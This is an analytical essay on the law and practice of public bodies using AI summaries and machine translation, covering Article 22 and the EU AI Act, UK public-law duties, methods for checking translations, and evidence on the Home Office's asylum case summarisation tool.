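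However, a neutral summary, unlike a poor credit score, does not point to a particular outcome, so two officials could read the same summary and reach opposite decisions. The gap in protection is also smaller when one public body holds the source, the summary and the decision, because the person can seek all three from that body. If every influential text counted as a decision, Article 22 might also cover search results and automatic transcripts, which would extend the word "decision" well beyond its ordinary meaning.

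The second argument is stronger for a factual summary that an official reads alongside the source. The first is stronger if the summary also includes judgments, such as that an account is inconsistent or a claim is weak, and officials nearly always follow them. The hardest case is a neutral summary that officials read instead of the source. The *SCHUFA* judgment does not settle this case, and a public body would be unwise to rely on winning it. If officials' written reasons never go beyond the summaries, that would be a warning sign that they are not reading the sources.

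The European Commission proposed a new wording for Article 22 in November 2025, so anyone applying it should check the version in force.

### Meaningful human involvement in UK law

British courts may take *SCHUFA* into account, but it does not bind them, because the Court decided it after the UK left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has also replaced the underlying rule, Article 22 of the UK GDPR, with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision is now "based solely on automated processing" if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it.

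Under the new wording, a formal sign-off is not enough, but Parliament did not specify how much involvement would be enough. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. Ministers can make regulations specifying what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

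An official has a good claim to meaningful involvement if she understands the source, is free to reject the output and can justify her decision without it. The formal power to reject summaries is not enough if she approves 40 an hour. The involvement must also be "in the taking of the decision", which excludes an expert who only tested the software last year.

The UK now allows many significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, provided that the organisation tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. But a significant decision based even partly on sensitive data, such as data revealing someone's religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, can't be solely automated unless the person explicitly consents or a narrow set of legal conditions applies. Asylum interviews are full of this kind of information.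 If a court found that officials merely approved what a summary implied, the decision itself could be unlawful, even if the Home Office had notified the applicant.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems by their intended purpose. Its list of high-risk uses includes helping authorities examine asylum applications and evaluating people's eligibility for essential public benefits. The list does not include ordinary meeting-note tools or software that groups consultation responses.

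Under Article 6(3), a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, such as sorting incoming documents, and tasks that only prepare for an assessment. It also covers improving work a person has finished, and detecting departures from earlier patterns of decision-making without replacing a human assessment. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

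The recitals, which explain the purpose of the rules, list indexing, searching, text processing and the translation of initial documents as examples of preparatory work. They exempt tools for this work because such tools have very little effect on the assessment that follows. A supplier could reasonably argue that a summary tool belongs on the list, but it is hard to claim so little effect for a summary that officials read instead of the transcript, or for a translation like the one in the Pashto speaker's case.

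A supplier that relies on the exemption must document its reasons. A public body buying the tool should ask for that document and compare it with how its staff will actually work. A tool designed to help officials find passages could be documented as exempt, but officials could still end up reading only its output.

Article 14 requires systems that stay in the high-risk category to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Awareness alone is weak protection, since the annotators in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment deferred even to labels marked as AI-generated. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite a broader objection from the researcher Ben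 Green, who argues that people cannot perform the oversight that policies expect of them, so the policies make faulty tools look legitimate.

The power to disregard an output is more useful, provided officials can use it without penalty. The Act partly addresses this by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

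These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties for the listed uses, including asylum and benefits, now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI built into regulated products begin on 2 August 2028. The Act will apply to asylum authorities in EU countries, but not to how the Home Office handles asylum claims in the UK.

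### Inquiry and fair procedure in public law

The rules on automated decisions protect people only if human involvement falls below a certain level. Ordinary public law requires UK public bodies to decide rationally and fairly however much an official is involved, so it is often more relevant when AI outputs are only advisory.

The legal opinion for the Open Rights Group tries to apply these duties to AI summaries in detail. The group commissioned it to show how campaigners can challenge the government's use of AI, through dialogue or in court. Robin Allen KC and Dee Masters of Cloisters Chambers and Joshua Jackson of Doughty Street Chambers signed it on 22 February 2026, and the group published it in March. The opinion is legal advice to a client and binds nobody. The barristers worked from public information, without the Home Office's arguments in reply.

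One duty they discuss, the *Tameside* duty, is named after a 1970s case about a council's schools and requires a decision-maker to take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed for the decision. The barristers argue that this duty is especially demanding when the Home Office adopts a tool for asylum claims, because a mistake can be so serious. In their view, the department should find out how often the outputs are wrong and whether they make decisions worse or disadvantage particular groups. It should also consider whether something other than AI would save as much time, and keep monitoring the tools once in use.

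The Home Office ran and published a pilot, and it has checked some summaries since. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, puts the share that specialists checked between April and July at 0.3%. A small random sample can fairly estimate the overall error rate, so the percentage alone doesn't prove that the Home Office's inquiry was inadequate. But a sample of a few hundred could easily miss a problem confined to applicants from one country.

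A second duty requires the official deciding a claim to consider all the relevant evidence. The barristers say she must properly consider each relevant fact herself, even if the software has processed it. They accept that she can use the summary as an aid if she also properly considers the whole source. In another footnote, they say that officials do not appear to be delegating their decisions to the tools, on the current understanding of how the tools work. If officials rely on a wrong summary, the decision may also be unlawful because it rests on a material error of fact.

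A good counterargument is that decision-makers have always used summaries. In *National Association of Health Stores* (2005), the Court of Appeal accepted that a minister need not know everything that civil servants know, but must know enough that nothing legally relevant is left out. On that reasoning, relying on a summary is not unlawful in itself, and whether it is lawful depends on what the summary omits. But a civil servant who writes a briefing has read the papers, understands the decision and can explain why she left something out. An asylum official's job is also more specific than a minister's, since she must assess whether one person's account is credible.

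The barristers suspect that officials rely on the summaries in practice. They argue that it is difficult to see how the tool would save time if officials had to read every transcript carefully to confirm the summary. This is a fair challenge but not proof, because a summary could help an official find her way around a transcript that she still reads in full. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) cites a similar description from a Home Office spokesperson, who said that the tools only help caseworkers navigate interview records and policy information. If that is their purpose, the department should be able to explain why an index would not be enough.

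The opinion's other main concern is fair procedure. The barristers argue that applicants have a right to know that AI is being used and how, and to receive the summary, because they are well placed to correct it. The Home Office has said that it will not tell them, since officials must still review the full transcript. The strength of that reason depends on whether officials do read it all. If they do, the summary resembles an official's private notes, which applicants would not normally expect to see, but if they rely on the summary, applicants are being judged on a version of their own words that they have had no chance to correct.

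The opinion also draws on the government's AI Playbook, which tells departments to have people validate high-risk decisions influenced by AI, and to reconsider using AI where the risks are too high. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* reports that the Home Office has confirmed it did not follow the Playbook's principles. The barristers think departments are unlikely to have a direct legal duty to follow the whole Playbook, but they expect it to influence how courts judge what is reasonable and fair.

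No court is known to have ruled on the two asylum tools by late October 2026. The Open Rights Group called for an independent inspection and based its October findings on ministers' answers, ministers' letters and freedom of information responses. Bot Mutiny reports that the borders inspector has asked the group for more information while choosing topics for next year. An inspection could show how officials use the summaries, but it would not decide whether that use is lawful.

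Two other 2026 rulings involving the Home Office give some idea of how a court might approach the question, although neither concerned AI summaries. Bangla Mirror's *UK government acted unlawfully by forcing torture survivors to share rooms* (2026) describes a High Court judgment that the Home Office had failed to consult two charities and to assess how a new asylum accommodation policy would affect survivors of torture and trafficking, despite longstanding evidence of serious risk. The department could still try to reintroduce the policy, but only after doing both.

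The Home Office won the other case, which concerned its online-only system for proving immigration status. Computer Weekly's *High Court dismisses judicial review against eVisa system* reports that the judge accepted that faults in the system caused people real difficulties, but found that the department acted rationally in refusing to provide a backup. He gave weight to its recognition of the problems and its 12-month plan to reduce them. A challenge to AI summaries may therefore have a better chance if it targets a missing assessment or consultation than if it argues that using AI was irrational.

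## Setting up machine translation

An official who doubts a summary can read the transcript, but if she doubts a translation from Pashto, she can't check it against the original unless she reads Pashto. If her manager tells her to "check the output before relying on it", she can check only that the English is grammatical and fits the rest of the file, and a wrong translation can pass both tests. Checking the translation's accuracy requires a second person who reads both languages, or a translator who produces an independent version.

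In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker and questioned him for several hours over a Facebook photo of himself next to a bulldozer. Facebook's translation tool had turned his Arabic caption, a morning greeting, into "attack them" in Hebrew. No Arabic-speaking officer read the caption before the arrest, according to The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026), a blog post that retells press reports and court cases. Translation tools are much better now, but the police could have avoided the arrest even with the old one, because anyone who read Arabic would have seen the mistake in seconds.

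The direction of translation also matters, because some checks work in only one direction. When a public body translates its own letter for a claimant, the official understands the original but can't read the translation. When a claimant writes in, the official can read only the translation.

### Sorting texts by purpose

A public body should decide what a translation is for before deciding how to produce it. Four purposes cover most of the work.

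| Purpose | Example | Method | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the gist | Finding out which team should handle a letter in Polish | Raw machine output | None, if officials use it for nothing else |
| Informing the public | A web page about vaccination | Machine output that a translator corrects | The translator compares every sentence with the original |
| Evidence | A witness letter in an asylum appeal | Human translation, or machine output that a qualified translator corrects and signs | The translator has no connection to either side |
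| Legal effect | A consent form or an eviction notice | Human translation | A second person who reads both languages compares the two texts |

Raw output can also be good enough for low-stakes public information that would otherwise stay untranslated, and the European Commission uses it this way on its website. It is riskier when a single word can cause a dispute. The Professional Interpreter reports that NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, ended an AI subtitling service in 2025 after the service mishandled the name of disputed islands.

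Correcting machine output is usually quicker than translating from scratch, but translators may anchor on the machine's version. They should therefore read each source sentence before looking at that version, and translate the most important passages without seeing it. If they are rewriting most sentences, they would do better to start again from the original.

The purpose of a translation can also change, often without anyone noticing. A clerk translates a letter to find out which team should handle it, and three months later an official quotes the same translation in a refusal. The translation is now evidence and needs to be checked as evidence before the refusal is sent. Officials can only do this if they know how the translation was made, so that should be recorded.

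The person who checks must be competent and independent. In the tribunal case involving the ChatGPT translation, the witness's daughter compared the two versions. She may have done it well, but a relative has an interest in how the letter reads. US health regulations restrict the use of relatives as interpreters for a similar reason. A hospital can rely on a child to interpret only in an emergency, while it finds a qualified interpreter. It can rely on an untrained adult companion only in such an emergency, or if the patient asks for this in private with a qualified interpreter present. Those rules cover conversations, but a relative who translates a document has the same conflict of interest.

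### Naming the authentic version

If two language versions of a text disagree, the authentic version determines what the law requires. A public body should therefore state on every translation which version is authentic and where readers can find it. For example, when India's Supreme Court publishes translations of its judgments in regional languages, it includes a notice telling litigants that the translation is there to help them understand the judgment and that the English text is authentic.

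Some texts have several authentic versions. Canada's federal statutes have equal force in English and French, so an error in either version is an error in the law itself. Officials who quote legislation in a letter should copy the wording from the authentic version in the reader's language, if there is one. If they put the whole letter through a translation tool instead, the tool will produce its own wording for the statute, and a small difference from the official text could mislead the reader about her rights.

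A notice that the English version prevails protects the public body more than the reader. A tenant who reads only Polish will act on the date in the Polish letter. If that date is a week too late, she will miss her deadline, and the notice will only make her responsible for the mistake. Translators should therefore check deadlines, amounts and instructions even in a translation with no legal force, and a public body that sends out a wrong date should honour it.

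### Dealing with doubtful passages

Officials need somewhere to send a passage they are unsure about. The simplest arrangement has four steps:

1. The official marks the passage and notes which part of her decision depends on it.
2. A qualified translator reads the passage in the original, with the paragraphs around it, before seeing the machine's version.
3. If the original is itself ambiguous, the official asks the person who wrote it what they meant.
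4. Until she has an answer, she doesn't rely on the passage.

Under this arrangement, officials mark only what looks doubtful, so they can miss errors that read fluently. Some passages should therefore go to the translator automatically. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026) cites research by Sharou and Specia on the errors most likely to have serious consequences, which include wrong dates, times, amounts, currencies and names. Negations should also go to the translator, as should any apparent contradiction between a translated text and something else the person said. The translator needs to recheck only the dates that the official plans to use in her reasons, not every date in a long file.

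### One missing word

Suppose an asylum applicant writes in Spanish, "La policía no me devolvió el pasaporte", which means "The police did not give me back my passport." The translation tool drops the negation and produces "The police gave me back my passport." At her interview, the applicant says she crossed the border on foot at night because she had no passport.

The official sees a contradiction and concludes that the applicant is not credible. She also reasons that police who wanted to arrest the applicant would be unlikely to return her passport, so the applicant was probably not at risk. Her refusal letter gives both reasons, which result from a single missing word.

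The official couldn't catch the error by rereading the English, because the sentence reads normally. If she translated it back into Spanish, she would get another sentence she can't read. She could put the original through a second tool, which would probably keep the negation, and she would then see that the two translations differ. But agreement between the tools would be weak evidence that the translation is right, since tools trained on similar text can make the same mistake. A colleague who reads Spanish would spot the word "no" immediately. Under the arrangement above, the official would have sent the sentence to a translator because of the contradiction alone, before holding it against the applicant.

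A current tool would very likely translate such a short Spanish sentence correctly. Errors are more likely in long sentences with several negatives and in languages the tool handles less well. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* cites research that found that negation is a persistent source of machine translation errors across language directions.

### Measuring translation quality

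The most informative way to measure translation quality is to have people mark the errors. An annotator compares the translation with the original, selects each wrong word or phrase, and records the error's type and severity. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), two professional annotators independently marked each text in a set of long texts from the web. A second annotator is worth paying for because a public body can then see how much its results depend on who did the marking.

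*MAATS* (2025) describes an automated translation system built around this kind of marking and lists the main types of accuracy error. A translation can add or omit something, give the wrong meaning, leave words untranslated or get a name wrong. It can also contain fluent text unrelated to the source.

Severity is harder, because researchers define it in different ways. The instructions quoted in *M-MAD* (2024) reserve "critical" for errors that inhibit comprehension. By that standard, the passport sentence contains no critical error, because the official understands it easily. According to *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of errors in translated manuals for farm machinery, a 2021 research competition counted an error as critical if it changed the meaning in a way that had health, safety, legal or financial consequences. That definition suits public bodies much better. A public body should give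 its annotators a similar one, with examples from its own cases.

Annotators' marks are usually converted into a score. If the scoring deducts one point for a minor error and five for a major one, a translation with eight misplaced commas loses eight points and a translation with a single wrong date loses five. The second translation gets the better score, although only its error could make someone miss an appeal. Critical errors therefore need their own count and limit. The limit should be zero for evidence and texts with legal effect.

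Human annotation is slow, so developers mostly rely on automatic scores. Some programs compare a machine translation with a human *reference translation*. Others do *quality estimation*, predicting how good a translation is from only the source text and the translation. Quality estimation is tempting for a public body because it needs no translator and can score every document as it arrives.

Automatic scores are useful for comparing tools. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes a translation system for 1,600 languages, reports that these scores agreed with human judgement in most cases but poorly reflected which words in a sentence mattered most. In one example, human evaluators would have given a translation a low mark for losing crucial information, but its automatic scores were much higher than expected.

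Studies that plant errors in translations have found similar gaps. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) found that every automatic measure it tested scored a real translation higher than one with its words shuffled. But the measures were poor at detecting wrong tenses and wrong titles, and none was reliable for all types of error. Classical Chinese is an unusual test, but detecting errors has also been difficult in modern languages. In the 2021 competition, the best system for detecting critical errors in English-to-German translation scored 0.55 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *INVAR-Agri* also cites a test, designed to expose weaknesses, in which a strong quality estimation model failed to detect that negations had been removed and words replaced by their opposites.

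Software is better at finding wrong numbers. *INVAR-Agri* cites rule-based programs that find errors in numbers and units with high precision, meaning that most of the errors they flag are real. A public body can run one on every translation at almost no cost, as long as nobody takes a clean result to mean that the rest of the text is right.

Averaging makes all of this worse. Even when the software detects a bad sentence, the average can hide it. If 99 sentences each score 0.90 and the bad one scores 0.30, the average is 0.894, almost the same as for a document with no bad sentence.

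Even a small error rate can matter in hospital instructions. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2019 study of Google Translate on emergency department discharge instructions, which tell patients what to do once they are home. Most translations were accurate, but 2% of the sentences in Spanish and 8% of those in Chinese risked significant harm. If errors were independent, a 20-sentence set of instructions would have a 33% chance of containing at least one harmful sentence in Spanish and an 81% chance in Chinese. Today's error rates should be lower, but patients still need every sentence about their medicines to be right.

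Mehandru and colleagues also tested whether quality estimation software would catch such sentences. Three physicians who read both languages judged 28 sentences that Google Translate had translated into Chinese, and found that nine could cause moderate to life-threatening harm. The quality estimation software gave two of the nine its best label, "consistent" with the source, and rated another five as keeping most of the meaning. Only two got its worst label. The sample was small and deliberately included many difficult sentences, and the quality estimation software dates from 2021.

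### What back-translation can reveal

*Back-translation* means translating a translated text back into its original language and comparing the two versions. In September 2017, a Kansas state trooper used Google Translate to ask a driver, Omar Cruz-Zamora, for permission to search his car. The tool produced "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which is closer to "Can I look for the car?" Cruz-Zamora agreed, and the trooper found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. A federal court excluded the evidence because Cruz-Zamora had not clearly consented to a search.

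The Professional Interpreter reports that when someone put the Spanish question back through Google Translate, it came out as "Can I find the car?" The trooper could have done the same at the roadside, and he would have seen from the odd result that something was wrong. Back-translation works in cases like this because the person checking knows what the original was supposed to mean.

Checking a translation by translating it back into English can hide an error. Suppose a tool translates "take once a day" into Spanish but leaves the word "once", which means eleven in Spanish. If the tool also leaves the word unchanged when translating back, the doctor sees her own correct instruction, while the patient reads an instruction to take eleven a day. The check can also raise a false alarm when the translation is right but the tool makes a mistake translating it back.

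In Mehandru and colleagues' experiment, 65 physicians who knew no Chinese decided whether to give the translated sentences to a patient. One group saw quality estimation labels and the other saw back-translations. The labels improved physicians' decisions overall, but back-translation was better at exposing the errors with the highest clinical risk. A hospital that cares most about preventing serious harm might therefore prefer back-translation, even if it leads to a few more mistakes about harmless sentences.

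*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) compared four aids for judging translations in a study of 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. Each participant judged 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 information, half of them good enough to share and half needing review by a bilingual person.

| Aid | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Questions answered from the original and from the back-translation | 76.5% |
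| Back-translation | 71.6% |
| Written explanation by a language model | 69.3% |
| Highlighted errors in the Spanish text | 64.7% |

Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The gap between the first two aids could be due to chance. Highlights helped least, unsurprisingly, since they marked words that participants couldn't read. Participants found the language model's explanations as helpful as back-translations, but the explanations led them to abandon a correct answer nearly twice as often (13% of cases against 7%).

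Even with the best aid, participants got nearly a quarter of their decisions wrong, and they were generally better at recognising good translations than at spotting bad ones. The bad translations contained planted errors, so the percentages may not hold for mistakes that tools make on their own. Still, the result is a reason not to let an official who doesn't read the language approve an important translation with the help of software.

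The question-and-answer method comes from *AskQE* (2025), by the same researchers. A language model writes questions about the original, such as how many days a patient should isolate, and answers them twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation. If the answers differ, the translation may be wrong. This method focuses on facts rather than wording, but it misses any error that disappears in the back-translation. The researchers thought a good translation tool was unlikely to hide errors this way, and expected back-translation to cause false alarms at worst.

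Back-translation doesn't help an official check a letter that arrives in a language she can't read. If the letter is in Pashto, translating the English version back only gives her more Pashto, and translating that into English again shows only whether the tool is consistent. Ki and colleagues say that back-translation doesn't suit people who read only the language of the translation. Public bodies can use it to screen their own outgoing letters, but incoming evidence needs a person who can read the original.

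### Languages with little training data

A tool's results in French or Spanish are a poor guide to its results in a language with less training text. In a 2023 wire story on TRT World, critics of machine translation said that tools trained mostly on English tend to interpret other languages through English. One translator estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan asylum cases he had worked on. This estimate comes from one person whose work brings him the failures, and it predates current models. It is still a good reason to ask for test results in Dari and Pashto before using a tool on Afghan cases.

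Such results may themselves be unreliable. *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) rechecked human reference translations in FLORES+, a collection that researchers use to test translation tools in many languages. The reviewers found 13 critical errors in Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar, compared with four in Japanese, one in South Azerbaijani and none in Asante Twi, a language of Ghana. They marked 34 Japanese sentences as correct but only one Jinghpaw sentence. Because tools are scored on how closely they match the references, one that translated Jinghpaw perfectly could score lower than one that repeated the references' mistakes.

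The Asante Twi result shows that a language with little training text can still have sound test material, so a public body should judge each language separately. Before approving a tool for a language, the body can have it translate about 50 passages from past cases and ask two qualified readers to mark critical errors. If the body can't find two readers, it can't check the tool's ordinary output either, and it should use the tool in that language only to get the gist.

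If 5% of passages contained a critical error, a sample of 50 would include none of them about 8% of the time. The test can rule out a bad tool, but officials still need a translator for any passage they base a decision on.

### Rules that require human review

US health care has one of the most explicit rules. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes, including against people with limited English. The regulation that implements it, eCFR's *§ 92.201 Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, allows machine translation but requires a qualified human translator to review it in three situations:

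- the text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or access to care;
- accuracy is essential; or
- the original contains complex, technical or non-literal language.

Nguyen (2026) points out in *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services* that many health care documents are likely to meet at least one of these conditions. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* reports that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) justified the requirement by citing studies that found error rates too high for health settings. Those studies predate today's tools. HHS rejected a request to require human review of every machine translation and did not require hospitals to tell patients when they use one.

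The requirement that a translator review certain texts was still in the official regulations on 20 July 2026, but other parts of the legal framework have changed. A federal court struck down the gender identity provisions in the same rules, according to IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026). HHS has also stopped using disparate impact, meaning unequal effects without proof of intent, to determine discrimination under Title VI, an older civil rights law, according to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). The review requirement does not mention disparate impact, so it can remain in force without that standard. But Section 1557 takes its ban on national origin discrimination from Title VI, so HHS may enforce language rights less vigorously. A hospital should check the current text of the regulations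 before relying on the requirement.

US states have mostly chosen to require disclosure. Nguyen reports that Texas requires health providers to disclose their use of AI, and that California requires a disclaimer on AI communications if no human has reviewed them. A bill pending in California in May 2026 would go further by excluding unreviewed AI output from the legal definition of a translation. Disclosure is the weaker protection, because a patient who learns that software translated her instructions still can't tell which sentence is wrong.

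In India, the Kerala High Court's 2025 policy for district courts requires a qualified translator or the judge to verify AI translations. A judge can do this properly only if she reads both languages, as many judges in Kerala do, so other judges would need the translator. In Canada, federal departments must have a professional translator review high-impact translations from GCtranslate.

### The cost of review and the cost of going without

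Human review takes time and money, and people may be harmed while they wait for it. About 28.5 million people in the United States had limited English in 2024, according to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026). In a survey described in Becker's Hospital Review's *What the New U.S. Civil Rights Language Access Report Means for Healthcare*, 30% of adults with limited English who had used health care in the past three years had trouble understanding a provider's instructions, and 27% had trouble filling a prescription or understanding how to use it. The article also cites a study in which hospitalised children whose parents had limited English were twice as likely as other children to be harmed by their medical care.

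A patient who can't read English is also at risk if she goes home with English instructions because the translator was busy. An unchecked translation should therefore be compared with whatever she would otherwise receive. HHS took this view in a December 2024 letter, which Nguyen describes. In an emergency, a hospital may give a patient a machine translation immediately, as long as it warns her that there may be errors and a translator reviews the text as soon as practicable. This works if the hospital can reach her before a mistake does serious harm. The hospital can correct a wrong appointment time the next day, but a wrong dose could harm her before then, so a nurse should go over the medicines with her through a telephone interpreter before she leaves.

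Review can also pay for itself. According to the same US Commission on Civil Rights report, summarised by Becker's, professional interpreters can shorten hospital stays and reduce readmissions enough to cover their cost. Reviewing written translations is different work from interpreting, so the saving may not carry over in full.

Translators can avoid much of the work by preparing standard texts in advance. Suppose an office sends 1,000 benefit letters in Polish, each 900 words long, and 850 of those words never change. A translator can translate the fixed part once and then check only the 50 words that vary in each letter, for a total of about 51,000 words instead of 900,000. She must also check that the inserted words fit the sentences around them, since Polish verbs and adjectives can change with the reader's gender.

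Staff have to use professionally translated texts once they exist. In 2018, a Pennsylvania state trooper stopped Vismani Canales Carmenates, who spoke only Spanish, and used Google Translate to ask for his consent to a search. The tool left some of his longer answers untranslated and turned one into nonsense about a bear and a suitcase. The Professional Interpreter reports that the trooper had professionally translated consent forms in his car. A court excluded the evidence, and an appeal court upheld that ruling in 2021.

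Evidence in an asylum claim rarely follows a template, so translators have to work through it case by case. Translators for rare languages may be hard to find, and the tools are often weakest in those languages. An official can use the machine translation to identify the passages that seem to matter and book an interpreter to read those first. If she is ready to grant the claim on other evidence, she can do so without waiting for the rest of the translation. If she is inclined to refuse it, a translator should go through the whole document first, because the tool may have mistranslated a passage that would help the applicant.

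## Setting up summaries of case files

Officials can check a summary of an English transcript without a translator, but only by reading the transcript, which the summary was meant to spare them. The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool (ACS) is a well-documented example. The department published an evaluation of the tool's pilots, and MPs and campaigners have since obtained some figures on how it performs in everyday use.

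### What the 2024 pilots measured

The Home Office ran two eight-week pilots in the same two decision-making units. In May and June 2024, 60 decision-makers used the summaries while a comparison group of 15 worked without them. In September and October, 45 used them and 15 did not. The test groups logged 334 cases and the comparison groups 95. On average, the test groups took 23 minutes less to review transcripts, a 32% reduction.

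Technical specialists read every summary before a decision-maker could use it. They removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information, and those cases went ahead in the usual way. The pilots therefore tested the tool with specialist screening, which is safer and more expensive than using the tool alone. The 23 minutes covers only the decision-makers' time, not the hours the specialists spent.

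After the first pilot, 26 of the 60 users answered a survey. Most (77%) felt that the summary helped them understand a case quickly, and 65% wanted to keep using the tool, but only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information. Six people (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries, even though specialists had already removed the bad ones. With so few responses, the true figure among all users could easily be 10% or 40%. Only six people answered the second survey, and the Home Office left their answers out.

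The Home Office also looked for signs that officials relied too much on the summaries. Reviewers used Calibre, the department's quality assurance tool, to score a sample of decisions from both groups. About the same proportion passed in each group, and the reviewers linked none of the failures to ACS.

This comparison could have detected a very large decline in the quality of decisions, but not a moderate one. Suppose reviewers had scored all 429 logged cases, and 60% of the comparison group's decisions had passed. Even if the tool had lowered the pass rate to 50%, the difference could have been due to chance. The reviewers scored only a sample, so their comparison was even less sensitive. They would also have had to check the summary against the transcript to discover that a fact missing from the decision had been left out of the summary too.

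The scores may not be reliable. Tuckett reports that when senior caseworkers checked the specialists' quality assessments of decisions in the year to October 2025, they found only 38% of the assessments satisfactory. His inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions had met the department's quality standard that year, while the Home Office's own figure was 62%, and nobody could reconcile the two. These problems arose the year after the pilots, but they are a reason not to put much weight on two groups having similar scores.

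The other evidence came from 11 interviews, in which no user felt that a summary had influenced a decision. Wang and colleagues' experiment on product reviews suggested that people are poor judges of whether a summary has influenced them. Officials may admit in interviews that they skip the transcript, but sincere denials of influence don't show that the summaries had none.

The department could learn more from a small experiment with closed cases. It would delete one important fact from each summary, then give one group of officials only the transcripts and another group the same transcripts with the summaries. If the group with summaries mentions the deleted facts less often in its reasons, officials are to some degree relying on the summaries in place of the transcripts.

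### Where the 23 minutes come from

If the 23 minutes saved is 32% of the review time, officials took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 minutes with one. They are supposed to read the whole transcript either way. Illingworth (2026) argues in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript.

A less worrying explanation is that the summary saves time on rereading. Decision-makers often come back to a case some time after the interview, and pilot users described the summary as a refresher. Suppose an official used to spend 45 minutes reading the transcript and 27 minutes rereading parts of it to remember the case. A summary could remove most of the rereading without shortening the first reading, which would be a fairly safe way to save time.

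The refresher explanation is weaker for an official who did not conduct the interview. Tuckett found that decision-makers were leaving at a rate of 42% a year, typically after about 11 months, so colleagues probably inherit some of their cases. Those colleagues get their first impression of the applicant from the summary.

Transcript length would help to settle the matter, but the Home Office's evaluation gives no average. At about 50 pages an hour, an official can read some 40 pages in 49 minutes, and slightly fewer if she also reads the summary. She could have read a 30-page transcript in full, but not a 50-page one. A public body that runs a similar pilot should record the length of each transcript and ask officials to log their first reading separately from any rereading.

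### The rollout and the dispute over checking

The Home Office put ACS into operation on 27 April 2026. A week earlier, when asked about the asylum tools' error rates, Norris had cited the pilot's figures of 9% and 23%, although the second measures users' confidence, not errors. The department's evaluation had recommended fixing the tool's known limitations before a full rollout and monitoring it continuously in the early stages. According to Norris, the arrangements for evaluation and feedback were still "being set out" on the day ACS went live.

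In the same answer, Norris said that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. In a June briefing, the Open Rights Group objected that nobody requires them to check the AI output against the original material. An earlier answer gives the objection some support. When an MP asked whether caseworkers had standard operating procedures for the asylum tools, Norris replied that the policy search tool had none, and described ACS as an aid without saying whether it had any.

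Both statements can be true, because an official could read the transcript on Monday, write her decision from the summary on Thursday, and comply with the minister's rule without ever comparing the two. The department's quality checks might not catch this, because they assess whether she considered the documents submitted in support of the claim, and the summary is not one of them.

An official who reads the transcript closely and reasons from it hardly needs to compare it with the summary separately, because a faulty summary will do little harm. The risk is greater when she reads the transcript in a hurry. The Home Office could address both situations by requiring officials to cite the transcript, by question number, for every interview fact they use in a decision. An official who has to find the passage will see whether the summary was right about it, but she won't find facts the summary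 left out unless she reads the rest.

### Results since the rollout

Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026. According to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, 22% failed a first assessment. The specialists then examined 56 at a second stage, and 30 failed, which is 15% of the full sample. Illingworth, who read some of the department's replies to freedom of information requests, gives the first-stage results as 139 passes and 45 failures, which does not account for the other 19 summaries.

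Both failure rates are higher than the pilot's 9%. If the specialists chose the 203 at random, the 15% figure implies a true rate of roughly 10% to 20%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the increase. But the pilot and the later checks used different standards. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries with missing information. Illingworth quotes the Home Office's explanation that a summary now fails if it is not useful for getting oriented in the case, or if it scores 2 or below for factual consistency. The marking form also has a relevance score, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score cannot fail a summary.

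A summary could therefore omit the main threat against an applicant and still pass, unless the specialist decides the omission makes it useless for orientation. This suggests the current failure rates understate omissions. They may also overstate errors compared with the pilot, since some summaries may have failed only because they were unhelpful.

In the pilots, a failed summary never reached a decision-maker, but now most summaries reach one without a specialist seeing them. The often-quoted figure that specialists checked 0.3% of summaries rests on an estimate of 70,000 cases, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries ACS produced. Even if it produced only 10,000, a 15% failure rate would mean 1,500 unfit summaries. Officials can report faults to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. He points out that voluntary channels always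 under-report, but seven is so few that officials either rarely notice the faults or rarely think them worth reporting.

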